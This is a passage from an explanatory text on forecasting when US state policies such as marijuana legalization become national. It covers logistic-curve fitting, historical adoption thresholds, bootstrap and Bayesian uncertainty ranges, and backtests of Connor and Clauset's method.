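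Two problems that King and colleagues identify also apply to Connor and Clauset's forecasts. Successive totals depend on each other, and a curve with no random element leaves out chance variation in future years, so its uncertainty grows too slowly as the forecast extends further ahead. The 25% figure does not carry over directly, because Connor and Clauset get their ranges by resampling the adoption dates instead of calculating standard confidence intervals. Measurement noise is also a smaller problem with state laws, whose dates are public, than with Ebola cases.

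Long stretches without adoptions also weigh heavily in the fit, because every year adds a term to the sum whether or not any state acted. Connor and Clauset saw this with "stand your ground" laws, which let people use deadly force in self-defense without first trying to retreat. One state passed such a law in 1994, the next followed in 2005, and a large group acted in 2006. When they fitted curves to the first five adoptions, some of the resampled curves put national action after 2050, and 2054 came out more likely than 2024. They attribute this to overfitting the slow early years. When they used all 25 adoptions available by 2018, the forecast no longer included dates after 2043.

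The choice of P0 can change the forecast by decades. Suppose only one state has a law for ten years, a second adopts it in year 11 and three more in year 12. With P0 held at 1/50, the best-fitting r is about 0.075, and the curve takes about 52 years from the first adoption to reach 25 states, even though the total has just gone from one to five in two years. If P0 can fall to 0.005, a quarter of a state, the curve takes 24 years. But 0.005 is the lowest value on the list, a sign that the grid is too narrow.

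Later totals also affect the fit because they are larger, so the gaps between them and the curve can be larger too. In the marijuana fit at r = 0.30, the 2016 gap alone accounts for over 60% of the sum of squared errors. *A Retrospective Study of the Effects of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions on Influenza* fits new cases alongside running totals partly for this reason.

### Fitting each state's yearly decision

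Maximum likelihood picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. According to *Forecasting the final disease size*, least squares is equivalent to maximum likelihood if the errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread at all times. Adoption counts don't fit this assumption, because they are small whole numbers and their spread changes as a policy catches on. Instead of using least squares, a forecaster can write down the probability of what each state did in each year.

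Suppose A states have the law when a year begins. In the logistic equation each remaining state then faces a rate of adoption of rA/50, and if that rate holds all year, its chance of adopting is

h = 1 − e^(−rA/50)

A state that adopts contributes a factor of h to the likelihood, and a state that doesn't contributes 1 − h. Multiplying these factors over all states and years gives the likelihood of the whole record. It is easier to work with its logarithm:

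ln L = Σ [n·ln h + m·ln(1 − h)]

Here n is the number of states that adopt in a year and m is the number still without the law at the end of that year. The forecaster can use the same grid of candidate values, but now keeps the r with the largest ln L. P0 is no longer needed, because each year starts from the actual count.

For the marijuana series, this gives an r of about 0.29, close to the least-squares value. It rises to 0.33 if 2018 counts as half a year. The estimate is imprecise. With seven adoptions after the first two, the likelihood gives a conventional 95% range for r of about 0.12 to 0.56.

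The two methods disagree much more about the invented law with the ten-year wait. Under the model, most years with only one adopter pass without a new adoption, so ten such years don't lower the maximum likelihood estimate of r nearly as much. That estimate is 0.32, which puts the 25th adoption in about year 19, counting forward from the five states in year 12.

A probabilistic model can also show that the logistic equation is missing something. At r = 0.29, the probability that no state would legalize marijuana in any of 2013, 2015 or 2017 is only about 3%, yet none did. The likely reason is that legalization was spreading through ballot initiatives, most of which go to voters in even years. Ohio did vote on a measure in 2015, but rejected it. Maximum likelihood as set out here also assumes that states' decisions within a year are independent, which may not be true.

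Langrené and colleagues note that maximum likelihood gives the most precise estimates in large samples but can go wrong if the assumed probabilities are wrong, whereas least squares is less sensitive to that error. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) reports no consensus on which is better for the Bass model, and that every method is unreliable with only a few early observations.

 

One remedy is to borrow the growth rate from a similar policy that has spread further. In October 2014, when only Colorado and Washington had legalized recreational marijuana, Pacific Standard's *What Same-Sex Marriage Means for the Future of Recreational Weed*, which Clauset co-wrote, applied the curve for same-sex marriage to marijuana. It predicted that the 30th state would legalize in 2025, 13 years after the first votes. Because support for legalization in 2012 was 1.5 times support for same-sex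 marriage in 2004, the article also tried a spread 1.5 times as fast. This shortened the 13 years to just under nine and moved the date to 2021.

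## How many adoptions does it take before a national government acts?

In a 2014 Pacific Standard article, Joel Warner and Aaron Clauset estimated when marijuana would be legalized nationally. To do this, they first had to choose a threshold, the number of states at which the federal government might step in. They looked up seven policies that had spread from state to state before national action, counting constitutional amendments as national action, and calculated the share of states that already had each policy when that action came.

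| Policy | National action | Share of states | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol prohibition | Eighteenth Amendment, 1919 | 40% | 19 of 48 |
| Women's suffrage | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | 81% | 39 of 48 |
| Minimum wage | Fair Labor Standards Act, 1938 | 58% | 28 of 48 |
| Interracial marriage | *Loving v. Virginia*, 1967 | 68% | 34 of 50 |
| Legal abortion in some circumstances | *Roe v. Wade*, 1973 | 40% | 20 of 50 |
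| Drug benefits for older people | Medicare Part D, 2003 | 54% | 27 of 50 |
| No sodomy law | *Lawrence v. Texas*, 2003 | 72% | 36 of 50 |

The average is 59%, which Warner and Clauset rounded to 60%, or 30 of the fifty states. They added that the percentages show no universal tipping point, and they cited the political scientist Andrew Karch as saying the field had no answer yet. Because there are only seven cases and they vary widely, the average is uncertain, with a conventional 95% range of about 44% to 74%, or 22 to 37 states.

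People believed in a threshold long before anyone tried to measure it. Ballotpedia quotes the suffrage leader Susan B. Anthony, who did not know "the exact number of States we shall have to have" but expected that number to act "automatically and resistlessly" on Congress. In 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt told the movement to "Go, get another State."

### What counts as having acted

Other records give different shares for five of the seven policies, mostly because they count different things. The Center for American Women and Politics' *Women's Suffrage in the U.S. by State* (2014) lists 15 states that gave women the vote before the Nineteenth Amendment, or 31% of the 48. Another 12 let women vote for president, which brings the share to 56%. Reaching 81% would presumably require including still narrower rights, such as voting in school elections.

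The threshold for the minimum wage is even harder to determine. Smith (1939), in *State Minimum-Wage Laws and Orders*, counted 25 of the 48 states (52%) with such laws at the end of 1938. But 24 of the laws covered only women and minors, and litigation was holding up the other, Oklahoma's. The federal act also covered men, so a forecaster who counted only state laws that did the same would put the threshold at one state.

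Scientific American's *Lessons from before Abortion Was Legal* reports that by 1972, 13 states had loosened their abortion laws and four had repealed them. Those 17 states were 34% of the total, but *Roe* went well beyond most of the looser laws, and the four states with repeals were only 8%. The Commonwealth Fund reports that 22 states (44%) had drug assistance programs serving Medicare beneficiaries in 2003.

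For prohibition, the count depends on which date is treated as national action. *Enactment of State Prohibition Laws, 1851-1924* lists 26 states (54%) as dry when Congress proposed the Eighteenth Amendment in December 1917, and 32 (67%) when the states completed ratification thirteen months later. Ratification required 36 states, so at least four of them voted for a national ban they did not have at home. Seven other states had adopted prohibition in the 1850s but lost it to repeals or court rulings. An adoption curve that ignores those reversals would show 33 states in December 1917 instead of 26.

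The average of the seven falls to 40% using the lowest of these figures for each of the five policies, and is 56% using the highest. A forecaster could defend any threshold from 20 to 28 states on the same seven cases, as long as the adoption curve and the threshold count the same thing.

### Eighty-one policies that became national

Warner and Clauset's seven policies are also famous, and all of them became national. Connor and Clauset built a much larger set that includes some policies that did not become national. They combined 85 policies from Walker's collection, 95 from Boehmke and Skinner's and six from a Bloomberg article, then removed prohibition and 15 policies on which the federal government had acted before any state or in the same year as the first state. Of the remaining 170 policies, 81 became national.

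The thresholds of those 81 policies are spread almost evenly from 1 to 49 states. Their mean is 24.8, close to the usual rule of thumb of 50–60% of the states, but Connor and Clauset say this match is misleading. Nearly as many policies had a threshold below 13 or above 37 as had one in between.

The average is a poor guess here because most cases don't lie near it. If every number from 1 to 49 were equally likely, a forecaster who always guessed 25 would miss by about 12 states on average and come within five states only 22% of the time. The 30-state threshold would do worse, since 59% of the policies would have become national before a thirtieth state adopted them.

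The threshold may depend on the policy. For example, child-safety laws might need fewer states than tax laws, or laws that start in California might need fewer than laws that start in Wyoming. To test this, Connor and Clauset described each policy by 40 yes-or-no traits. Thirteen covered its subject and eleven covered the era in which it began. The rest covered the early adopters' region, whether they had a professional legislature, and whether they ranked among the top five states for wealth, urbanization, large or small population, ideology or a reputation for innovation.

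They then fitted a linear regression with a lasso penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful traits toward zero. The procedure, called cross-validation, splits the policies at random into four groups, fits the model to three and uses it to predict the thresholds in the fourth. Connor and Clauset repeated this over 1,000 random splits and scored the predictions with

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors of the mean)

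A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than guessing the mean for every policy has an R² of 0. Gray's R² values measured the fit to the data used to estimate the equation. On policies a model has not seen, R² can be negative, because the model may have learned chance patterns in the policies it was fitted to. No split gave an R² above zero. The predicted thresholds clustered around the mean and, if anything, fell slightly as the true ones rose.

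A threshold of about 25 states is the best of the predictions Connor and Clauset tried, but it is still a poor one.

### Does the count move Congress?

The word "threshold" suggests a trip-wire, but the states may have had little to do with the timing of national action.

In *Policy Attention in State and Nation*, Lowery, Gray and Baumgartner (2008) compared changes in the number of bills introduced in state legislatures with changes in the number of congressional hearings, across twelve policy areas in the late 1990s. They found little sign that the states' attention affected Congress's. Their related work had found that congressional hearings did affect the number of state bills, in the same year and the next. Bills and hearings measure attention rather than adoption, and a few years could easily be too short a period to show a slow buildup of pressure.

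According to *Vertical Diffusion and the Shifting Politics of Electronic Commerce* (2016), state laws on sales tax for internet purchases affected the options that Congress considered early on, the language its members used and, less consistently, who cosponsored bills. This influence faded as the debate went on. If that is typical, state adoptions help put a policy before Congress but don't determine when, or whether, Congress passes it.

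Federal attention to a policy can also increase the number of states that adopt it. McCann, Shipan and Volden (2015) found that congressional hearings and bills on smoking stimulated state antismoking laws between 1975 and 2000. A burst of state adoptions shortly before a federal law may therefore result from the federal debate, even though it looks like the cause of the law. Congress may also act against a policy that is only beginning to spread. Lowery and colleagues suggest that early state activity on same-sex marriage influenced the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996, in which Congress tried to contain it.

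National action can also come after a policy has stopped gaining ground. History News Network's *Five Things You Think You Know about Roe v. Wade* reports that sixteen states liberalized their abortion laws between 1967 and 1970, after which opponents regrouped and supporters stopped winning. When the Supreme Court decided Roe in 1973, the adoption curve had flattened well short of half the states.

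### Can traits show which policies become national?

Connor and Clauset used the same 40 traits to predict whether a policy would become national at all. One of their tools was logistic regression, which is easy to confuse with the logistic growth curve. It estimates the probability p of a yes-or-no outcome:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + … + b40x40

Each x is 1 if the policy has a given trait and 0 if it doesn't, and each b is the regression's weight for that trait. The left side is a log-odds, as in the growth curve, so plotting p against the sum on the right also gives an S. But the growth curve plots the share of states that have adopted against time, whereas logistic regression contains no time and no running total. It uses finished descriptions of many policies to estimate which traits go with national action.

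The other tool was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts the policies by a series of yes-or-no questions, so the forest can detect combinations of traits that a weighted sum misses.

| Method | Average accuracy | Middle 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess "no" | 0.523 | – |
| Logistic regression | 0.573 | 0.529–0.617 |
| Random forest | 0.569 | 0.523–0.612 |

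Always guessing "no" is right for 89 of the 170 policies, the ones that did not become national. Logistic regression got about 97 right, a gain of eight. The ranges come from splitting the same 170 policies in different ways, so they understate the uncertainty. With a new set of 170 policies, chance alone would typically change the accuracy by about 0.04, nearly as much as the gain.

To find the source of this weak signal, Connor and Clauset identified the five traits that the forest relied on most: whether the policy concerned corrections, whether it concerned health, whether it started in 1980 or later, whether its first adopter was in the South, and whether its early adopters included any of five innovative states. A forest that used only these five traits scored 0.518, no better than chance.

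Health policy shows how a few laws can create an apparent pattern. Nine of the 14 health policies that began in 1980 or later became national, all through two acts of Congress. Five were parts of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, and four were parts of HIPAA, a 1996 law on health insurance and medical privacy. The 81 national policies therefore represent fewer than 81 independent decisions.

### The "unique circumstances" hypothesis

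Connor and Clauset suggest that each policy's path may depend entirely on its own political circumstances, so that no general trait predicts either its threshold or its chance of national action. They call this the "unique circumstances hypothesis" and propose it as the default for later research to try to overturn. They think earlier researchers saw patterns because they studied successes. California, Texas and Massachusetts have started many policies that became national, and about as many that spread only partway.

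This seems a sensible default for forecasters, but as a claim about the world it goes well beyond the evidence, as Connor and Clauset partly acknowledge when they say that other traits might do better. Their 40 traits leave out public opinion, the president's position and who controlled Congress. They also measured some traits poorly. They rated each state's wealth by its average income from 1980 to 2010, and its ideology by an average for 1960 to 2006, even for laws that began to spread in the nineteenth century, so their data could hide a real effect of wealth in 1880. The threshold test could also have missed effects of moderate size, because it had only 81 policies for 40 traits and fitted each model to about 61 of those policies.

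The hypothesis does not cover the behavior of individual states, which DellaVigna and Kim could partly predict. A forecaster may know a good deal about which state will be the twentieth to adopt a policy but almost nothing about whether Congress will act afterward.

### What the threshold does to the date

In the marijuana fit, with r at 0.30 and a starting share of 0.04, the same curve gives very different dates for different thresholds:

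| Threshold, in states | 13 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 37 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing date | early 2019 | spring 2021 | mid-2022 | late 2023 | early 2026 | late 2029 |

Raising the threshold from 13 to 37 states delays the forecast date of national action by seven years, and only about half of the historical thresholds fall in that range. Changing how the curve was fitted to all the data up to 2018 moved the date of the 25th state's adoption by only about two years, so more careful fitting would do little to narrow the forecast of national action.

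The delay for each extra state follows from the crossing-date formula. Near a threshold share θ, raising the threshold by one state out of fifty adds about

1 / [50·r·θ(1 − θ)] years

At r = 0.30, each additional state takes a little over three months to adopt when the total is around 25 states, and about nine months when it is around 45. For a policy that spreads half as fast, thresholds of 13 and 37 states would be reached fourteen years apart.

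Nine states had legalized marijuana by July 2018 without national action, so its threshold, if it had one, could not be below nine. If every number from nine to 49 is equally likely, the average threshold rises from 25 to 29, which moves the central date from mid-2022 to late 2023. Connor and Clauset draw a threshold at random from the historical list for each run of the forecast.

### "When, if ever" and "whether"

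With its ceiling fixed at fifty states, the curve gives a crossing date even for a policy that Congress and the courts will never act on. Using that date to predict when, if ever, national action will happen therefore assumes that it will happen.

The Santa Fe Institute, where Clauset was an external professor, dropped the "if ever" when it summarized the 2014 article. Its summary said the federal government would probably take a stance on marijuana by 2025, after some 30 states had legalized it. The curve itself could predict only when the thirtieth state would legalize marijuana.

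To get the chance of national action by a given date, the forecaster has to multiply two probabilities:

P(national by date T) = P(ever national) × P(by date T, if ever national)

If thresholds from 10 to 49 states are equally likely for marijuana, the fitted curve has passed 17 of the 40 possible thresholds, or about 43%, at the start of 2023, when it is between 26 and 27 states. Connor and Clauset's data give a crude base rate for national action of 81 in 170, or 48%. Multiplying the two percentages gives about 20%, less than half of the 43% from the dates alone.

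The base rate may be inaccurate. The 89 policies without national action include recreational marijuana, which was still spreading in 2018, and counting it and any others like it makes the rate too low. Collections that favor widely adopted policies may make the rate too high. The rate also varies between groups of policies. Lowery and colleagues cite a finding that the national government later took up nearly 60% of the welfare experiments that states ran between 1978 and 1996.

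A larger problem is that the 48% covers policies from their first adoption onward, while a forecaster usually considers a policy that has already spread. A policy that has reached 25 states without national action did not stall early, which raises its chance of becoming national, but it also did not become national early, which lowers that chance. If thresholds are evenly spread, about 41 of the 81 national policies reached 25 states before national action. If a quarter of the other 89 policies also reached 25 states, that adds 22, and the chance of national action is 41 in 63, or 65%. If three-quarters of them did, the chance is 41 in 108, or 38%.

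The chance of national action may well fall near the top of the curve. Only about eight of the 81 policies would have reached 45 states before national action, so ten policies at that level among the other 89 would bring the chance below half. A national law may add little by then. For example, every state came to require children to attend school without a federal statute compelling it to.

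## How is a single date turned into a range of likely dates?

Connor and Clauset turn a single crossing date into a range by running the forecast 1,000 times, each time with a slightly altered copy of the adoption record and a randomly drawn threshold. The forecast probability of national action in a given year is the share of runs whose crossing date falls in that year.

They alter the record with a smooth bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws a new set of observations from the observed ones with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. The smooth version also adds a little random noise to each one. For the nine states that had legalized recreational marijuana by July 2018, one trial might go like this:

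1. Draw nine dates at random, with replacement, from the nine observed.
2. Add to each date a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of one, measured in years. About two-thirds of the dates then move by less than a year.

| Date drawn | 2012 | 2014 | 2014 | 2014 | 2016 | 2016 | 2016 | 2018 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | +0.4 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +1.1 | −1.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
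| New date | 2012.4 | 2013.1 | 2014.2 | 2015.1 | 2014.8 | 2015.7 | 2016.6 | 2017.5 | 2018.1 |

3. Put the new dates in order and fit the logistic curve to them by grid search. Here the best pair is r = 0.28 and P0 = 0.045.
4. Draw a threshold at random from those of the 81 past policies that became national, say 37 states.
5. Record when the new curve reaches that threshold. Here it takes 14.6 years from the earliest date, which gives the start of 2027.

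The redrawing in step 1 accounts for chance in the timing of adoptions, since different elections and legislative sessions could have produced different dates. The noise in step 2 accounts mainly for inconsistent records, since some collections date a law by its approval and others by when it took effect. The random threshold accounts for uncertainty about when Congress or the courts will act, which Connor and Clauset could not predict from a policy's traits.

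The new curve nearly matches the one fitted to the real dates, but a threshold of 12 states instead of 37 would have moved the result from 2027 to early 2019. Even with the curve fixed at r = 0.30 and P0 = 0.04, the middle 90% of dates runs from late 2018 to late 2031 when thresholds are spread evenly from 10 to 49 states.

The number of trials limits the precision of the result. If a year's true share is 10%, its share among 1,000 trials will typically be off by about one percentage point, so the year with the largest share may rank first only by chance. More trials would reduce this error, but they would add no information about the policy.

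### Resampling five dates

The bootstrap works best with many observations, but Connor and Clauset sometimes apply it to only five adoption dates. Each draw then has a 4/5 chance of missing the first adoption, so all five draws miss it with probability (4/5)^5, or 33%. With ten dates the figure is 35%, so a longer record does not make the omission rarer. A longer record only makes the omission less harmful when the second adoption came soon after the first.

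"Stand your ground" laws show how far the forecast can move when a resample misses the first adoption. The first five adoptions came in 1994, 2005 and 2006, the same pattern as the invented law with the ten-year wait. For simplicity, this example leaves out the noise and holds P0 at the share of states in the first year. As with the invented law, the curve fitted to the real dates takes about 52 years to reach 25 states, which here means around 2046. If a resample misses 1994 and consists of two adoptions in 2005 and three in 2006, and the clock starts at the earliest date in the resample, r is 0.98 and the curve reaches 25 states in early 2008, 38 years sooner. A distribution built from such resamples mixes histories that include the eleven-year wait with histories that don't.

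Resampling also tends to shorten the record. A resample of five dates omits the first adoption, the last or both 58% of the time, but it still contains five adoptions. With the same number of adoptions in fewer years, the policy appears to spread faster. The noise partly offsets this, because it can make the earliest date earlier and the latest date later.

Another weakness of the bootstrap is that every resample has the same number of adopters as the real record. Nine states had legalized marijuana by July 2018, but the number might have been six or twelve if some votes had gone differently. The bootstrap never generates those histories. It also treats adoptions as independent events, whereas in the logistic equation each one raises the chance of the next.

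### Thresholds that the policy has already passed

Connor and Clauset draw from all past thresholds, including those the policy has already passed. But if 25 states have a law and the federal government has not acted, the law's threshold cannot be 12. They note that for "stand your ground" laws, which 25 states had by 2018, most trials drew a threshold the policy had already passed. They say this is why their forecast is highest in 2018 and generally falls afterward.

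They do not say how they dated those trials. They cannot have assigned them all to 2018, because that year received only about a tenth of the probability. Perhaps they dropped every trial whose crossing date fell before 2018. That would favor slow curves, because a fast curve is more likely to have crossed its threshold before then.

A better fix is to discard the thresholds below the current number of adopters and measure the wait from that number. The crossing-date formula gives this wait with the current share of states in place of P0.

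Take a policy that 25 states have adopted and that is spreading at r = 0.20, and suppose that past thresholds were spread evenly from 1 to 49 states. The first column below keeps every threshold and dates those already reached to the present:

| | All thresholds kept | Those below 25 discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Chance dated to the present | 51% | 4% |
| Chance within five years | 73% | 48% |
| Chance within ten years | 90% | 80% |
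| Median wait | none | 5.2 years |

The error grows with the number of adopters, so it makes a forecast from the first five states slightly worse and a forecast from 25 states much worse.

Discarding the impossible thresholds still leaves the assumption that the policy will become national, because the list contains only policies that did. With N adopters and evenly spread thresholds, the chance that national action comes before the next adoption is 1/(50 − N), which is 4% at 25 states, 20% at 45 and 100% at 49. The chance reaches 100% only because of that assumption, so a forecaster still needs to multiply the result by the chance that this policy ever becomes national.

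### What stays fixed in every trial

All 1,000 curves behind Connor and Clauset's range level off at fifty states, so the range doesn't include the possibility that a threshold is never reached. A lower ceiling can fit the early data just as well and produce a very different range. With a ceiling of 30 states and r = 0.32, the curve fits the marijuana series up to July 2018 slightly better than the fifty-state curve with r = 0.30. The 30-state curve reaches 25 states in spring 2025 instead of mid-2022, and it never reaches 30. If thresholds are spread evenly from 1 to 49, about 41% of trials with this curve would return no date.

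Forecasters who let the ceiling vary get a wider range of likely dates. Modis tabulates the uncertainty in the ceiling, the growth rate and the midpoint together in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, based on about 35,000 fits to simulated data. The uncertainty depends on how noisy the data are and how much of the curve they cover.

Every trial also uses the same symmetric shape and a growth rate that stays constant over time. An asymmetric curve might climb quickly and then take decades to level off, which would barely change the early dates but delay the dates for high thresholds. Each trial also assumes that future adoption follows its curve exactly, with no random variation from year to year. Each of these omissions makes the range too narrow, although the flaw with past thresholds can widen it on the early side.

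### Why the range is not a posterior distribution

Connor and Clauset interpret their distribution of dates as "a kind of posterior distribution". In Bayesian statistics, a posterior distribution gives the probability of each possible value after seeing the data. For the three numbers in the logistic equation, Bayes' rule is

π(r, P0, K | data) ∝ L(data | r, P0, K) · π(r, P0, K)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each combination of values before seeing any data on this policy. L is the likelihood of the observed adoptions under those values. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The forecaster rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one.

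The bootstrap measures how much the best-fitting growth rate, r, would change if the dates had been somewhat different. It uses no prior or likelihood for r, so it doesn't produce a posterior, which would measure how probable each r is given the dates that occurred. Bootstrap and posterior results are often similar when there is plenty of data, but they may differ when there are only five dates. Without a prior, the bootstrap also can't give an implausible fit less weight. In the "stand your ground" example, it keeps an r of 0.98, which would take a policy from 10% to 90% of the states in four and a half years.

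The thresholds are closer to a Bayesian treatment, because the list of past thresholds acts as a prior, but the update is missing. So far 25 states have acted without national action, an observation with a likelihood of zero under any threshold below 25 and one under the rest. Multiplying the prior by this likelihood removes the thresholds below 25 and leaves the others equally probable, as in the repair above.

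### Borrowing from earlier diffusions

According to Langrené and colleagues, forecasters began using Bayesian updating to predict diffusion in 1984, with priors based on expert opinion or the sales histories of similar products. For a policy, the prior for r could come from the growth rates of earlier policies, and the prior for K from how far those policies spread.

A growth rate borrowed from another case needs a wide range around it. Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted logistic curves to data from HATCH, a collection of historical data on technology adoption. They began with 5,990 national series on 130 technologies and kept 1,750 after removing poor fits and implausible rates. The median growth rate was 0.16, or 27.5 years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Rates ranged from about 0.02 to 1.00, so the same climb took between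 about 4.5 and 220 years. The true range is wider, because they discarded any rate above 1.00. No combination of technology and country traits that they tried accounted for more than 32% of the variation, so even a carefully chosen precedent is a weak guide to the next case. Warner and Clauset's 2014 forecast for marijuana used a growth rate from a single precedent, same-sex marriage.

HATCH covers things like appliances and power plants, not laws, and Greene and colleagues estimated a separate ceiling for each series. Its median can still show how a prior works. In the logistic equation, a year that begins with A adopters should bring about rA(50 − A)/50 adoptions. Let E be the sum of A(50 − A)/50 over the observed years, so that the expected number of adoptions is rE. If n states adopt, the likelihood is approximately proportional to

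r^n · e^(−rE)

A convenient prior is the gamma distribution, which is proportional to r^(a−1)·e^(−br). Multiplying the two gives another gamma distribution, with mean

(a + n) / (b + E)

Setting a = 2 and b = 10.5 puts the prior's median at 0.16 and half of its probability between 0.09 and 0.26. This prior has the weight of two adoptions. The table applies it to marijuana at two dates, with the ceiling fixed at fifty states:

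| Data up to | n | E | r, data alone | r, with prior | 25th state, data alone | 25th state, with prior | 95% range, with prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 2 | 3.84 | 0.52 | 0.28 | autumn 2019 | autumn 2023 | 2019–2047 |
| July 2018 | 7 | 21.28 | 0.33 | 0.28 | early 2023 | late 2023 | 2021–2030 |

At the end of 2014, the prior cuts the estimated growth rate almost in half because the data include only two new adoptions. By July 2018 there are seven, and the prior changes the predicted date by less than a year. The two forecasts with the prior agree so closely by coincidence, but in general a prior keeps early forecasts from changing sharply with every adoption.

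The ranges extend further after the central date than before it. In July 2018, the range starts a little over two years before the central date and ends more than six years after it. The wait is proportional to 1/r, so a value of r below the central estimate delays the date by more than a value the same amount above it advances the date. These ranges are only for the date the 25th state adopts the policy. To forecast national action, the forecaster would repeatedly draw r from its posterior and a threshold from those still possible.

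### Tests on products and technologies

The tests of Bayesian diffusion forecasts described here concern products and technologies. Millions of people, households and firms adopt these, while at most fifty states can adopt a state policy.

*A Forecasting Comparison of Classical and Bayesian Methods for Modelling Logistic Diffusion* (Bewley and Griffiths, 2001) compared the two methods on yearly data for music compact discs in twelve countries, using three variants of the logistic curve. The Bayesian forecasts were more accurate when the median of each predicted distribution was used as the forecast. The Bayesian intervals also matched the outcomes better in both width and asymmetry. A follow-up, *The penetration of CDs in the sound recording market* (Bewley and Griffiths, 2003), used the same market to compare 12 model specifications, including some with four parameters. Connor and Clauset's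 1,000 trials do not address the choice of specification.

*Predicting future insurance markets*, a study of electric cars in Germany, used published estimates for earlier products as its prior and let each simulated future wander randomly around its curve. A version without the prior kept the random wandering but used a single best estimate of the speed. Its intervals were "far too narrow" and shifted drastically as data came in. The Bayesian intervals, which used the prior, started very wide and narrowed with more data. The Bayesian version still needed a fixed ceiling, 41 million cars, because the early data were not enough to estimate it precisely.

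A hierarchical model estimates the prior itself from many diffusions at once. In the European Central Bank working paper *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022) built one for 14 digital technologies in 30 countries. Each combination of country and technology has its own logistic curve, whose speed and timing are each the sum of a country part and a technology part. The ceiling also combines a country part and a technology part, through a formula that keeps it between zero and 100%, and an extra parameter allows the curve to be asymmetric.

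The technologies' speeds come from a shared distribution, whose center and spread the model also estimates. The speed estimate for a new technology therefore starts as a blend of the earlier ones and depends more on the technology's own data as they accumulate. Hoffreumon and Labhard describe this as a middle course between treating each technology as completely different and treating them all as the same. They do not share timing between technologies, because the year one invention caught on doesn't help predict when another will. They chose a deliberately vague prior for the ceiling.

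One test of the ranges is to record where each actual outcome fell within its forecast distribution. If the ranges are right, a tenth of outcomes should fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution, a tenth in the next, and so on. With one to four years of data on a technology, forecasts for the following year came close to this. Forecasts up to five years ahead were worse. Too many outcomes fell near the top of the range, which means adoption tended to exceed the forecasts. A forecaster of state policies usually needs to look further ahead than that.

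The model also estimated a higher ceiling for internet calls and teleconferencing than for the internet, which they require. Hoffreumon and Labhard suspect this happened because the pandemic pushed people online in 2020, making adoption of the technology look as if it were still accelerating. A burst of state laws after a single event could distort a policy forecast in the same way.

A version for state policies would estimate the shared distribution of growth rates from policies instead of technologies, using a collection such as the 602 that DellaVigna and Kim studied. The collection would have to include policies that stalled after a few states, or the prior would be too high for both the growth rate and the ceiling.

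## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Connor and Clauset ran backtests on two policies that had already become national, giving the method only the early adoption dates and comparing its forecast with what happened. In 2018 they also published forecasts for two policies that were still spreading, and Clauset and Joel Warner had published an earlier set in 2014. By December 2026, one of these published forecasts had come true, slightly early. The central dates of the others had passed without the predicted events.

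### Same-sex marriage and cold medicine

Connor and Clauset ran two backtests. The first was on same-sex marriage, which became legal nationwide in 2015, eleven years after Massachusetts became the first state to allow it. They made one forecast using the dates of the first five states, then repeated it with the first ten. The second backtest was on laws that restrict the sale of cold medicines such as Sudafed, which contain an ingredient used to make methamphetamine. By Connor and Clauset's dating, Oklahoma passed the first of these laws in 1996, and a federal law followed in March 2006, when 25 states had such laws.

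Each forecast spreads its probability over many years, using 1,000 runs with resampled dates and random thresholds:

| | Marriage, first 5 states | Marriage, first 10 | Methamphetamine, first 5 | Methamphetamine, first 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true year | about 8% | about 10% | 7.6% | 7.0% |
| Within two years of it | 38.7% | 43.6% | 38.8% | 26.3% |
| Ten or more years after it | 18.4% | 17.5% | 17.7% | 32.2% |
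| Equivalent even spread | 13 years | 11 years | 13 years | 19 years |

For same-sex marriage, 2015 was among the three most likely years in the five-state forecast and the most likely year in the ten-state forecast. Connor and Clauset call the model "remarkably accurate" here. The last row of the table, which is not theirs, helps readers judge that claim by giving the number of years over which a forecaster would have to spread the probability evenly to put the same share on the five years around the true date. A forecaster who thought in 2009, when the fifth state acted, that national action was equally likely in each of the next 13 years would have given 38.5% to the years 2013 to 2017, compared with the method's 38.7%.

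Thirteen is an easy number to pick in hindsight. An even spread over ten years would have scored 50%, and one over twenty years 25%. The logistic curve is clearly better than a straight line. After Massachusetts, the next four states took five years, and at that pace the 25th state would have come in 2034. The curve predicted the acceleration, which is the main reason to use one, but it left the date about as uncertain as a sensible guess would have.

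The ten-state forecast should have been much sharper. The tenth state acted in 2012 or 2013, depending on whether California is counted from 2008, when same-sex couples could marry there for a few months. National action was then two or three years away, yet the share near the true date rose by just five percentage points. Part of the reason may be that some draws used thresholds the policy had already passed. These make up about a fifth of all draws here if past thresholds are evenly spread.

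### Why more data made the second backtest worse

For the methamphetamine laws, fitting the curve to the first ten states instead of the first five reduced the share of forecasts near the true date from 38.8% to 26.3%. It also nearly doubled the share that were ten or more years late. Connor and Clauset explain that states six to ten joined fairly slowly, which lowered the fitted growth rate just before adoption sped up. In the latter part of 2005, 15 states passed such laws, raising the total from 10 to 25.

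No reasonable growth rate would have produced that jump. Going from 10 states to 25 raises the log-odds of adoption by ln 4, or 1.39, so doing so within a year requires a growth rate of at least 1.39. The marijuana series up to 2018 gives a rate of about 0.30, at which the same rise takes 4.6 years. If each state decided separately, with its chance of adopting set by the number of earlier adopters, a jump this large would happen less than once in a thousand times. The states were probably responding to something they all faced at once. Congress was working on its own bill during 2005, and federal attention can prompt state laws, as McCann, Shipan and Volden found for smoking.

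The burst reduced the forecast's accuracy less than the curve's. Connor and Clauset say that the random thresholds control for the burst "to some degree". For example, if one run draws a threshold of 12 states and its curve reaches 12 in 2006, that run counts toward the right year even though its curve is 13 states short of the true total. A backtest on the date of national action therefore tests the curve and the threshold together. Because an error in one can hide an error in the other, the backtest doesn't show that the curve predicted the number of states.

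### What two cases can establish

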